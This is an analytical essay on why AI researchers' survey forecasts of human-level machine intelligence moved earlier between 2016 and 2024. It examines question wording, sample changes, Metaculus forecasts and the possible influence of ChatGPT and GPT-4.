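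The forecast dates don't have this problem. In both rounds, 62% of all respondents gave a usable answer to the HLMI question. For FAOL, the figures were 27% in 2022 and 28% in 2023. If people had been leaving before these questions in 2022, that year's shares should have been much lower, so they evidently gave their forecasts before they left.

### Asking the same people again

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again to see how their individual answers had changed. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October. A technical error left some questions out for part of the sample, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020.

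The researchers wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four (24%) replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to usable HLMI forecasts from both surveys. A little over three years after their first answer, these people got the same question, with the original definition of HLMI and the same way of asking.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of authors from the 2018 conferences. Of the 524 who responded, 296 gave usable forecasts, 289 of them for HLMI. The new sample got a different definition of HLMI, which is met when machines collectively can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

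| Group | Date from the 2016 survey | Date from the 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the 2016 survey and the new 2019 sample | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 people who answered both times | 2062 | 2076 |

The 2016 survey's date for the full sample is 2058 here instead of the usual 2061 because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently. They drew a single curve from the respondents' median k and median θ instead of averaging the individual curves.

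The 49 people's combined date for HLMI was fourteen years later than before, while the passage of time without HLMI would have moved it by only a year or so. But the change isn't statistically significant, and with so few people, a few large revisions can change the result a lot. Those who replied may also have been unrepresentative. Only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, although the researchers found no significant association when they considered all the demographic variables together.

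If the fourteen-year change was real, individual researchers changed their forecasts while the survey average barely moved. The new sample's date was almost the same as the 2016 date, so newer authors would have had to be more optimistic than the veterans, enough to offset the veterans' growing doubts. The new definition may also have helped keep the average steady. Doing 90% of tasks better than the median worker is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker, so people with unchanged beliefs should have given an earlier date in 2019. The new sample gave a slightly later one, which suggests that it too was a little more sceptical than the 2016 respondents.

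By contrast, the new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 narrower milestones, including a bestselling novel (almost 25 years earlier) and success in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates (29 years earlier). The dates were earlier even though the new question was stricter, asking when somebody would achieve the milestone and make it public, not just when it would become feasible. Within the new sample, people's milestone forecasts did not correlate significantly with their HLMI forecasts.

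This is hard to reconcile with the later ESPAI rounds, in which the dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later than in 2016. Zhang and colleagues had only about 37 forecasts per milestone, and they combined answers differently, which may have affected the comparison.

A few forecasts could also be checked against events. The 2016 respondents had given a 50% chance that AI would master the full set of Atari games by late 2033, and the 2019 respondents by 2024. In March 2020, about half a year after most of the 2019 respondents had answered, DeepMind announced a system that did it. Overall, though, researchers weren't too pessimistic. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were.

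Zhang and colleagues combined the new sample with the people they had contacted again, 373 in all, to analyze views on the long-run impact of HLMI. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 27% for one that is good on balance, 16% for a neutral one, 10% for one that is bad on balance and 2% for an extremely bad one. They also scored each person's answers on a scale from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.52 in 2016, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .08).

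The average probabilities from the 2022 ESPAI round give a score of 0.29 on the same scale. The 2022 respondents were therefore clearly more pessimistic than those of 2019, by even more than the published medians suggest. A quarter of the 2022 answers are missing, so some of that difference may come from which respondents finished the questionnaire.

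## Changes in the questions and in what they were taken to mean

AI Impacts has barely changed its main questions since 2016, so new wording can't explain why the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier. But small differences in how a question is asked can move the answers by decades. The same words may also mean something different to people who have spent a year using chatbots.

### Changes to the questionnaire

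AI Impacts has added questions and made small edits to task descriptions, but has otherwise kept the wording the same. It even kept the mistaken 40-year option in the fixed-years version of the HLMI question. Respondents may take the years listed as a hint about when HLMI is likely, so changing 40 to 50 in 2023 could have moved the forecast date by itself.

In 2023, besides the new questions on risk, AI Impacts added seven tasks to the survey, including fine-tuning a language model and installing the wiring in a new house. It also added questions about what AI systems will be like in 2028 and 2043.

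A new question can affect the answers to old ones that follow it. AI Impacts notes that it changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. As a result, about half of that year's respondents rated scenarios such as deepfakes and growing inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction, whereas no respondents did in 2022. With these ordinary harms in mind, that half may have moved some probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad" when they judged the long-run impact of HLMI.

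The averages don't fit this explanation very well. The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points between 2022 and 2023, but the mean for "on balance bad" rose by only about one. Most of the rest went to the neutral and mildly good outcomes. A better test would be to compare the 2023 respondents who rated the scenarios with those who didn't, which is possible because the anonymised answers are public.

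Question order is less of a problem for the forecast dates because the timing questions must come early, with little before them to influence the answers. Almost everyone who started the survey answered at least one of them (711 of 738 people in 2022 and 2,752 of 2,778 in 2023), although more than a quarter of the 2022 respondents left before the end.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, asking when HLMI would reach fixed probabilities gave a horizon of 17 years, while asking how likely it was by fixed years gave 34. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the question rather than from who answered it.

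One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities version asks when the chance of HLMI will reach 90%, which suggests that it will. The fixed-years version lets a cautious respondent give a low probability for every year.

The 17-year difference between the two versions of the question is larger than the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. This is a good reason not to take the year 2047 too literally, but it doesn't rule out a real fall. About half the respondents got each version in both rounds, so both results contain the same kind of error, which should cancel out when they are compared.

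This argument holds only if the error stays the same. A change in the mix of versions could alter the error, but the mix was nearly even in 2023, with 875 answers to one version and 837 to the other. Moving five percent of the sample from one version to the other would change the combined date by only about a year.

The effect of each version could also have changed, so it helps to look at the two halves separately. Grace and colleagues point out that both 2023 horizons were shorter than the combined 2022 horizon of 37 years. This is enough to show that the horizon fell in the fixed-years half. The combined horizon must lie between those of the two halves, and the fixed-years half gave the later date in 2022, so its horizon that year must have been at least 37 years. It therefore fell by at least three years, of which a little over one was just the passage of time.

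For the fixed-probabilities half, comparison with 37 years can't show whether the forecast changed, because that half's 2022 horizon was already shorter. Yuen's test compares the two survey years directly for this half and shows that the horizon fell by 12.5 years. The forecast moved earlier in both halves, although the two versions of the question produced different dates for HLMI.

### Every task and every occupation

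The gap between the two milestones is even larger, at 69 years in the 2023 forecasts. AI Impacts asked some participants when machines could do every task (HLMI) and others when they could do every job (FAOL), so the gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi argues that the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates makes no sense and that researchers probably think more clearly about HLMI. He would treat the FAOL date as meaningful only when compared with answers to similarly worded questions in other years. According to Portfolio, the survey team still didn't know what caused the gap when it published the 2024 results, though it thought the definitions and the way of asking might contribute.

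The FAOL question lacks the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, so respondents may allow for a war or other disaster that stops research. But this can't explain much of the gap. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies roughly 30% by 2037, the midpoint. For FAOL, the chance by 2037 was 10%. If disasters were the only reason for the difference, respondents would have to see about a two-in-three chance of one stopping progress within fourteen years.

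The mistaken 40-year option doesn't explain much either. In the fixed-years version, the last option is a quarter further away for FAOL than for HLMI. Even if everyone had lengthened their forecasts by the same proportion, a 24-year horizon would have become 30 years, but the actual FAOL horizon was 93 years.

The questions that come before the FAOL question may matter more. Naming an occupation that will be among the last to be automated makes respondents think about the hardest cases, and they may reuse its date for FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities half, the two forecasts fell by similar amounts between 2022 and 2023 (31.7 and 37.5 years), while the HLMI forecast fell by 12.5. We would expect this if respondents based one date on the other, but two forecasts of similar length would also fall by similar amounts if both shrank by about a third.

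Thinking about the last occupation can't be the whole explanation, because respondents had already given a later date for AI researchers than others gave for HLMI. Perhaps respondents see an occupation as more than a bundle of tasks. When they read "every task", they may picture separate pieces of work, such as translating a document or reading a scan. An occupation also involves noticing what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

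Some respondents may also overlook the instruction to think about feasibility and not adoption. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question asks. If specialists can misread the question, people filling in a 15-minute survey can too. Such a misreading would fit thezvi's suggestion that respondents expect people to keep machines out of at least one job.

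An experiment could separate these explanations. AI Impacts could randomly assign respondents to three versions of the FAOL question: one without the preceding occupations, one with the sentence about disruption, and one with a reminder that adoption doesn't count. If one of these changes brought the FAOL forecast close to the HLMI forecast, that would identify the main cause of the gap.

### An extra example about bias

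AI Impacts ran an experiment of this kind on its question about safety research. All respondents in 2023 saw the four examples from earlier rounds, which include formal verification (proving mathematically that an AI system meets a specification) and policy research. Half also saw a fifth example, about identifying and reducing bias in AI models.

The fifth example made no detectable difference (p = .564). Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 respondents, the true effect is unlikely to be larger than about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction, or roughly 0.14 points on the five-point scale. The average answer rose by about 0.4 points between 2016 and 2022, although both surveys used the same four examples.

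Public discussion could have led more researchers to think of biased algorithms when they read "AI safety research", even without an example. That probably wouldn't have changed their answers much, because explicitly reminding people of bias didn't change theirs.

Examples can matter much more when people estimate very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events, and answers to different versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers may be less easily influenced because they know the subject and have more training with numbers, but they might also give lower probabilities of extinction if ESPAI included such odds.

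Some critics object to the tone of the whole questionnaire. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If he is right, the answers on risk are too high. But he also said the questions had the same slant in previous years, and a constant bias wouldn't explain why the answers changed.

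### The same words after ChatGPT

Some of the task descriptions are outdated. The 2023 survey stated that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples to recognise a kind of object, citing papers from 2015 and 2016. Other descriptions refer to theorems that mathematics journals would publish "today", or to training data "of the kind used now". These words refer to a different time in each round of the survey, even if the wording is unchanged.

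The larger milestones have no dates in them, but respondents in different years may still have imagined different things. In 2016, "unaided machines" that can do every task may have brought to mind a robot, or a distant descendant of the program that had just beaten a Go champion. In October 2023, many respondents probably thought of a better ChatGPT. A better version of a familiar product seems closer than something out of science fiction, so a respondent might give an earlier date without having learned anything about how fast AI is improving.

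The effect could also go in the other direction. Someone who has watched a chatbot write a fluent report full of invented facts may become stricter about what counts as doing a task. If she raises her standard whenever machines come close to meeting it, she will keep forecasting later dates.

The answers about nearby tasks contain some hints of this. One task, which machines could arguably do already, was to write short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm, such as sorting a list, from a specification and a few examples. In the fixed-probabilities half, the average horizon for this task fell by 2.5 years between 2022 and 2023. A horizon can't be less than zero, so the average must have been at least 2.5 years in 2022, although GPT-3 had been writing simple code since 2020.

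These respondents may have interpreted "concise, efficient, human-readable" code strictly, or they may not have known what language models could do. Their answers don't show which, because they were asked only to predict when a task would be feasible. An "already feasible" option, with a space to name the system, would help.

Researchers can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached even when they all read the same definition. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, while 3.9% thought it could never be built. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle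 l'humanité ?* takes this as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI means. If researchers can interpret a definition this differently in a single month, the typical interpretation could also change over several years.

The ESPAI forecasts of the time remaining until HLMI and until FAOL both fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, even though different people answered the two questions and the FAOL group had first thought about specific jobs. This is a reason to doubt that a change in meaning caused most of the fall, because a new idea of "machine intelligence" would have had to shorten both groups' forecasts by the same proportion. That is possible, but a general belief that AI is advancing faster is a simpler explanation.

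Forecasts for specific tasks moved less than the HLMI forecast, even in proportion to the time remaining. We might expect this if researchers had mostly changed their idea of HLMI rather than their view of what machines can do.

Social scientists use anchoring vignettes to detect such changes. In each round of the survey, respondents would read about the same imaginary system, for example one that can do all office work more cheaply than people but can't repair a pipe, and say whether it would count as HLMI. If 10% said yes in one round and 30% in the next, HLMI would have come to mean something less demanding.

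Interviews could also help track how respondents interpret the questions. When AI Impacts designs the survey, it asks test respondents to say aloud what they think the questions mean and how they arrive at an answer. If it repeated these interviews with the old questions in every round, it could compare interpretations across rounds. Neither method can recover what respondents had in mind in 2016, but both could show whether interpretations change from now on.

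### Why other surveys can't extend the series

ESPAI has no answers from before 2016 or after 2024. Other surveys cover some of those years, but their results may not be comparable with ESPAI's. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", the same term that AI Impacts uses. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. The Cybernews poll could be used for the period after 2024.

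| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | four groups of experts, including attendees of a conference on AGI | machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical person | a year for each given probability |
| ESPAI, 2016–2024 | authors at two, later six, leading venues | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | years for given probabilities, or probabilities for given years |
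| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers, including preprints | a system can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | one of several time ranges |

The dates in the 2016 results are more than ten years later than those in the 2013 results, but this doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic, because Müller and Bostrom's milestone is much easier to reach than AI Impacts'. A machine could do most professions as well as a typical person and still be worse, or more expensive, than people at many tasks. Someone could therefore have given very different dates in the two surveys without changing her mind. The groups surveyed also differed, and people who attend a conference on AGI may well expect it sooner than other researchers do.

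The chart would end with another steep drop, because the median answer in the Cybernews poll was three to five years, or around 2029 to 2031, more than a decade before ESPAI's 2042. In the poll, 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Including those who thought it already existed, 66% expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. But AGI as the poll defines it needs only a wide range of intellectual abilities, whereas HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The poll also had 103 respondents, so each percentage would have a margin of error of up to ten points even if they were a random sample.

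Choosing a time range also differs from giving probabilities. A researcher who thinks AGI will most likely arrive in four years may still give it less than a 50% chance by then. The poll's answers about risk are also hard to convert into probabilities. Asked whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% said this was very plausible and 33.3% said somewhat plausible. One person might use "somewhat plausible" for a 5% risk and another for a 40% risk.

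In O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A much larger share of researchers in ESPAI give extinction at least a 10% chance. The two results are compatible because naming a main concern is a different task from estimating a probability.

The survey team warns in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% doesn't tell the full story. A larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. When people answer in their own words, the percentage depends on whether the person classifying the answers counts a worry about losing control as a worry about extinction.

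The samples differ as well. According to AI Impacts, the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs ESPAI, so it is not a neutral judge, but any comparison of the two surveys would have to allow for these differences.

Nearly identical wording doesn't guarantee that two surveys' answers are comparable. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about extinction or a comparable loss of human control over the future. The question closely resembles ESPAI's, but it counts only catastrophes that AI causes before 2050, while ESPAI asks either about the next 100 years or about the future with no time limit.

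To compare surveys that use different definitions, researchers would have to put each question to a random half of the same sample. AI Impacts does this with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and the answers differ by more than 50 years. A difference of ten or fifteen years between surveys with different definitions is therefore not evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

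## Which events the timing points to

The HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This seems to reflect mostly a change in what researchers believed, since the known changes in calculation, respondents and wording account for little of it. Given the survey dates, the cause either happened after the summer of 2022 or was something most researchers hadn't taken in by then. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but the survey dates alone don't show that it was the cause.

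### The surveys and the events between them

| Date | Event | HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First ESPAI round | 2061 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3 | |
| April and May 2022 | Google presents the language model PaLM, OpenAI the image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind Gato, a single model that chats, plays Atari games and controls a robot arm | |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Second ESPAI round | 2060 |
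| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model | |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | |
| 30 May 2023 | A statement from the Center for AI Safety ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | |
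| 5 to 24 October 2023 | Third ESPAI round | 2047 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers | |
| December 2024 | Fourth ESPAI round | 2042 |

Events after October 2023 can't have caused the thirteen-year fall, and events before June 2022 could have caused it only if researchers took months or years to react.

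The surveys can't separate the effects of events that happened in the fourteen months between the two rounds. The results would be the same whether GPT-4 or ChatGPT caused the whole fall. The forecast date could also have fallen steadily, or all in one week, or to 2040 in the spring and then back up to 2047. Grace and colleagues mention ChatGPT, the two letters and governments' first moves towards regulating AI as background to the 2023 round, but they don't say which of these changed the forecasts.

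The five-year fall in 2024 is no easier to explain, because several events could have caused it. The preview of o1 came out about three months before that round, but other companies had also released rivals to GPT-4 since the previous round, and in July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If reasoning models caused the fall, forecasts for mathematics and programming should have moved the most. The 2024 answers on individual tasks could show whether they did, but Portfolio reports dates only for the two broad milestones.

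### Why GPT-3 left no visible mark

The 2022 survey opened two years after OpenAI presented GPT-3, but the forecast date for HLMI was only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Perhaps something else cancelled out the effect of GPT-3, or researchers were slow to recognise its importance, or most of them thought they could learn little about HLMI from it.

Other developments could have pushed the date later. Several companies failed to deliver the driverless cars they had promised by about 2020, and the forecast for truck drivers moved later between 2016 and 2022. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also gives weak evidence that doubt was growing before GPT-3. If researchers had become more sceptical by 2019, something must have made them less sceptical by 2022.

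Researchers' answers could also have changed and then changed back between the two rounds. On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction and revise it at any time. Its question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* is about when a single system will pass a set of tests that include language tasks and a video game. The median answer was 2032 in August 2020, shortly after GPT-3 came out, but 2047 by October 2021. If AI researchers went through the same enthusiasm and disappointment, a survey every six years would have missed both.

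It is also plausible that researchers were slow to recognize what GPT-3 could do. OpenAI kept a waiting list for it until November 2021, so many researchers could read about it but not use it. Those who worked on computer vision or robotics had little professional reason to follow it closely. The 2022 forecast for simple Python programs may mean that some respondents didn't know what GPT-3 could already do. If fewer than one in ten had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, as in 2023, most respondents had no forecast to revise when GPT-3 came out.

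The remaining possibility is that GPT-3 arrived roughly when researchers expected, which would have given them no reason to change their forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article on the accuracy of AI forecasts, expresses amazement that the 2016 respondents thought AI would probably be writing high school history essays in 2023. It mentions only one mistake among the forecasts they had been most sure of, that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by the time the article was published. Zhang and colleagues checked the 2016 forecasts against events and found the dates slightly too early, if anything, so researchers had no reason to bring them forward.

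However, ChatGPT also wrote high school essays roughly when researchers in 2016 had predicted AI would, and the forecast date for HLMI still moved thirteen years earlier. If systems that arrive on time don't change forecasts, that shift needs another explanation. Slow recognition fits both survey rounds better, because researchers could have paid little attention to language models in 2022 and much more in 2023.

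### Four explanations for 2023

Researchers could have given an earlier date because they saw new evidence of what AI could do, used a general-purpose system themselves, heard colleagues they respected speak out, or saw heavy news coverage of AI. Each of these causes would affect answers to the rest of the questionnaire differently.

| Explanation | HLMI date | Task dates | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
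| New evidence of capability | earlier | earlier, mainly for abilities that the new systems showed | no clear prediction |
| Personal use of a general system | earlier | earlier, mainly for tasks that researchers tried | unchanged or lower |
| Warnings from respected colleagues | earlier, if they said HLMI was near | little change | higher |
| Media attention | earlier | somewhat earlier for many kinds of task | higher |
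| Actual change from 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 1 year earlier on average, more for language | lower on the long-run question, same medians on extinction |

The predictions are only rough, and several of the explanations could be true at once. But the predictions differ enough for the survey results to be evidence against some versions of the explanations.

New evidence of capability explains why forecasts moved more for language tasks than for games, but it doesn't easily explain why the HLMI date moved so much further than the dates for tasks. If GPT-4 had shown that machines were ahead of forecasts on many tasks, the task dates should have moved much earlier too, except for tasks already expected very soon.

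The explanation works better if researchers were surprised by how many different things one system could do. Suppose a researcher in 2022 expects machines to manage translation, essays and programming within ten years, but thinks each will need a separate system. HLMI seems very far away to her, because thousands of other tasks would need their own systems too. A year later she sees one chatbot do all three passably. She may barely change her dates for those three tasks but move her HLMI date decades earlier, because the other tasks no longer seem to need separate systems.

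But GPT-3 could already do a range of language tasks, and Gato could do a wider variety of tasks, though none especially well. Researchers could have drawn the same conclusion by June 2022. To explain why they didn't, we have to suppose that GPT-4 was much more convincing, or that using a general system is more persuasive than reading a paper about one.

ChatGPT made the second kind of experience available to everybody. OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training in early 2022, before the second ESPAI round opened, so the November launch did much more to increase the number of people who could see what such a model did than to improve the technology. AI Impacts reports that the forecast for automating AI researchers moved up by 25 years, which fits this explanation well because AI researchers could try out a chatbot on their own programming and writing. The forecast for truck driving,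 which they couldn't test this way, hardly moved.

Personal use of AI might also help explain why the answers on risk didn't become more pessimistic. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 2,068 registered voters in the United States, in which the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than the others. But people who choose to try a new technology may have been less worried to begin with. The AI researchers in ESPAI had far more experience with AI than any of these voters, yet they were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

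Warnings from colleagues explain the results least well. The Center for AI Safety's statement mentioned extinction, and its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field. If many others had adopted their view, the 2023 respondents should have given higher probabilities of disaster than those of 2022. Instead, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. Even if the missing answers from 2022 exaggerate that fall, the results show no sign of a rise.

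The letters could still have had some effect that another influence cancelled out. Respected colleagues may also have changed researchers' forecast dates without changing their views on risk. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and said publicly that he now expected AI to surpass people much sooner than he once had. A researcher could have been persuaded by his view of the timing but not by his warnings about the danger. ESPAI didn't ask respondents whose opinions had influenced them, so its results can't rule this out.

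Media attention is the hardest to test, because many people learned about the other events through it. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, suggests that excitement about chatbots may explain why respondents expected an AI-written bestseller so much sooner. He also notes that the dates for truck driving and for a robot that can outrun people moved only slightly. General enthusiasm for AI should have brought those dates forward as well. News coverage in 2023 was also full of warnings, so if it had strongly influenced researchers, we would expect their answers on risk to have risen. Coverage may still have drawn the attention of researchers in other subfields to language models.

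In the 2024 round the forecast date moved another five years earlier, which suggests that the surprise of first using a chatbot did not cause the whole fall. Nearly every AI researcher had presumably tried one by October 2023, so if that surprise were the only cause, the date should have stayed near 2047 or moved later. Either the systems released in 2024 provided new evidence, or some researchers took more than a year to absorb what they had seen in 2023.

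The results fit best with researchers seeing for themselves, after November 2022, that one system could do many different things. This combines two of the four explanations, and ESPAI can't separate them because it had no question about how much each respondent had used these systems, such as the number of hours spent with ChatGPT. If heavy users had given much earlier HLMI dates than people in the same subfield who rarely used it, personal use would be a stronger explanation.

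### Forecasts that can be dated more precisely

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. One, which now refers to "weakly general" AI, is about a single system passing a set of tests. The other, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has more demanding requirements, including one for robotics. Neither requires a machine that does every task more cheaply than people, so both dates should be earlier than the one for HLMI. Comparing when the forecasts moved is more useful than comparing the dates themselves.

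| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| April 2026 | April 2028 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

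The mid-2057 figure is the least certain in the table. It comes from The Decoder, a German AI news site, which reported in the months after GPT-4 came out that the forecast date for general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. If the figure is right, about 17 years of that 25-year shift had already happened by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Forecasts for the weaker milestone also moved before ChatGPT's release. In a separate Metaculus question from July 2020, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first ...* (2020), participants predicted what date the site's best forecasters would give for general AI two years later. This must refer to the weaker milestone, because the question about the harder one didn't exist until August 2020. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, the 81 participants' median guess was May 2035. The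 top forecasters' date on 1 July was June 2030, about five years earlier. Some participants may have entered a guess in 2020 and forgotten to update it, but the difference suggests that forecasts moved quickly that spring.

ESPAI's 2022 round was open on that same 1 July, and its respondents gave almost the same HLMI date as those of 2016. Metaculus users, who forecast AI in their spare time, had already revised their forecasts in response to the models of spring 2022, but AI researchers as a group had not, or at least not yet. Since the evidence was public, this supports the idea that researchers were slow to recognize its significance.

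The forecasters may also have overreacted, or reacted to something that matters only for their question. One of them moved his forecast for weakly general AI from 2034 to 2026 in response to the news of Gato. He had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system that could handle both language and games, and Gato removed that doubt. That is a good reason to revise a forecast about Metaculus' tests, but it gives little evidence about when machines will be able to do every job.

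The composition problem also affects Metaculus. In spring 2022 the number of people forecasting on the weaker question rose by a quarter within about a month, from 284 to 354. The newcomers may have joined because the new papers alarmed them, so part of the fall may have come from their forecasts rather than from existing forecasters changing their minds.

The forecast date for general AI kept falling during the fourteen months between the ESPAI rounds. It was 2040 at the end of October 2022. Grace and colleagues cite a median of 2039 from 2023, presumably from early in the year, because *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives about ten years from 24 March, or around 2033. Most of the fall between October and 24 March therefore came in the first twelve weeks of 2023, when millions of people were trying ChatGPT and OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life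 Institute's letter appeared only two days before Leong's post, and the Center for AI Safety's statement came two months after it, so neither can have caused much of this fall. If researchers' forecasts changed at about the same time, the letters didn't cause that change either, but this timing is an assumption.

Some individual forecasters had also shortened their timelines before ChatGPT was released. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing power needed for AI that would transform the economy, had a median date of 2052. In August 2022, she updated her personal forecast to 2040. She had worked on the question for years and, like the Metaculus users, already had a forecast to revise, which most ESPAI respondents probably didn't.

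FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts published between 2023 and April 2026 by fifteen people and organisations, including Cotra, Bengio, Metaculus and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, most of those who changed their forecasts moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools and is one of the fifteen, chose forecasters it considers good, so they are not a representative sample of experts. It also treated somewhat different definitions as equivalent.

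Metaculus forecasts moved later in 2025 too. In August of that year, the forecast date for general AI was July 2032, more than two years later than the date forecast in February. By February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, and it has changed little since. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions gave October 2032, six months earlier than the February copy. The date for weakly general AI was August 2028, four months later than in Longterm Wiki's April copy.

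The last ESPAI round, in December 2024, came shortly before this turn towards later dates. If researchers' views shifted as these forecasters' did, their predicted date became later during 2025 and may have become earlier again since. A survey in late 2026 might then find a date close to 2042 again and show neither change.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in three independent methods: expert surveys, forecasting platforms and models of computing power. But the methods aren't entirely independent. The Metaculus question quotes an earlier survey, with a range from 2040 to well past 2100, so users see such results before they enter a forecast. The experts, forecasters and modellers also read about the same new systems. A shared shift in their forecasts is therefore good evidence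 that something in the world caused the change, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right.

### The reasons researchers give

ESPAI's main forecasting questions ask for years and probabilities, not reasons. The open-ended survey by O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about their worries, but not about why their forecasts had changed. Direct evidence of why forecasts changed therefore comes mostly from interviews and public statements.

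International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Bengio as saying that he and others had expected AI "in decades or centuries", but that it might take just a few years. He attributes his change of mind to capabilities arriving sooner than expected, which supports the first of the four explanations. But he is among the most prominent people in the field, and his reasons may not be typical of an author with one paper at NeurIPS.

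In 25 interviews, Field and colleagues asked why people did or didn't expect a clear path to automated AI research, and often asked what evidence would change their minds. In 22 of the transcripts, people discussed such evidence or the milestones they were watching for. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. Demonstrations of a new ability, such as success in a mathematics competition or the discovery of an algorithm, came up five times.

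Several participants cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks would take a person. One researcher at a leading AI company reasoned that if the trend in these measurements was real, you could calculate when systems would handle forty-hour tasks. METR had introduced the measure only about five months before the interviews, so at least some researchers take up new kinds of evidence quickly.

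People at the leading companies also described seeing fast progress firsthand. One former employee attributed most of the difference between insiders and academics to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone." He said people inside a company could remember the arguments for why progress would stop, and had seen them turn out to be wrong. ChatGPT may have given people outside these companies a similar experience in 2023, when they could watch a system do things they had thought were years away.

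The interviews also contain evidence of social influence. Participants said that colleagues with the same kind of employer tended to think alike. Some said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being taken for crackpots, and one said that scepticism was part of the culture in academia. At the leading companies, managers encourage such discussions. If people adopt the views around them, the letters and Hinton's departure could have mattered in 2023 by making early dates respectable among academics, even if they didn't make anyone more afraid of extinction.

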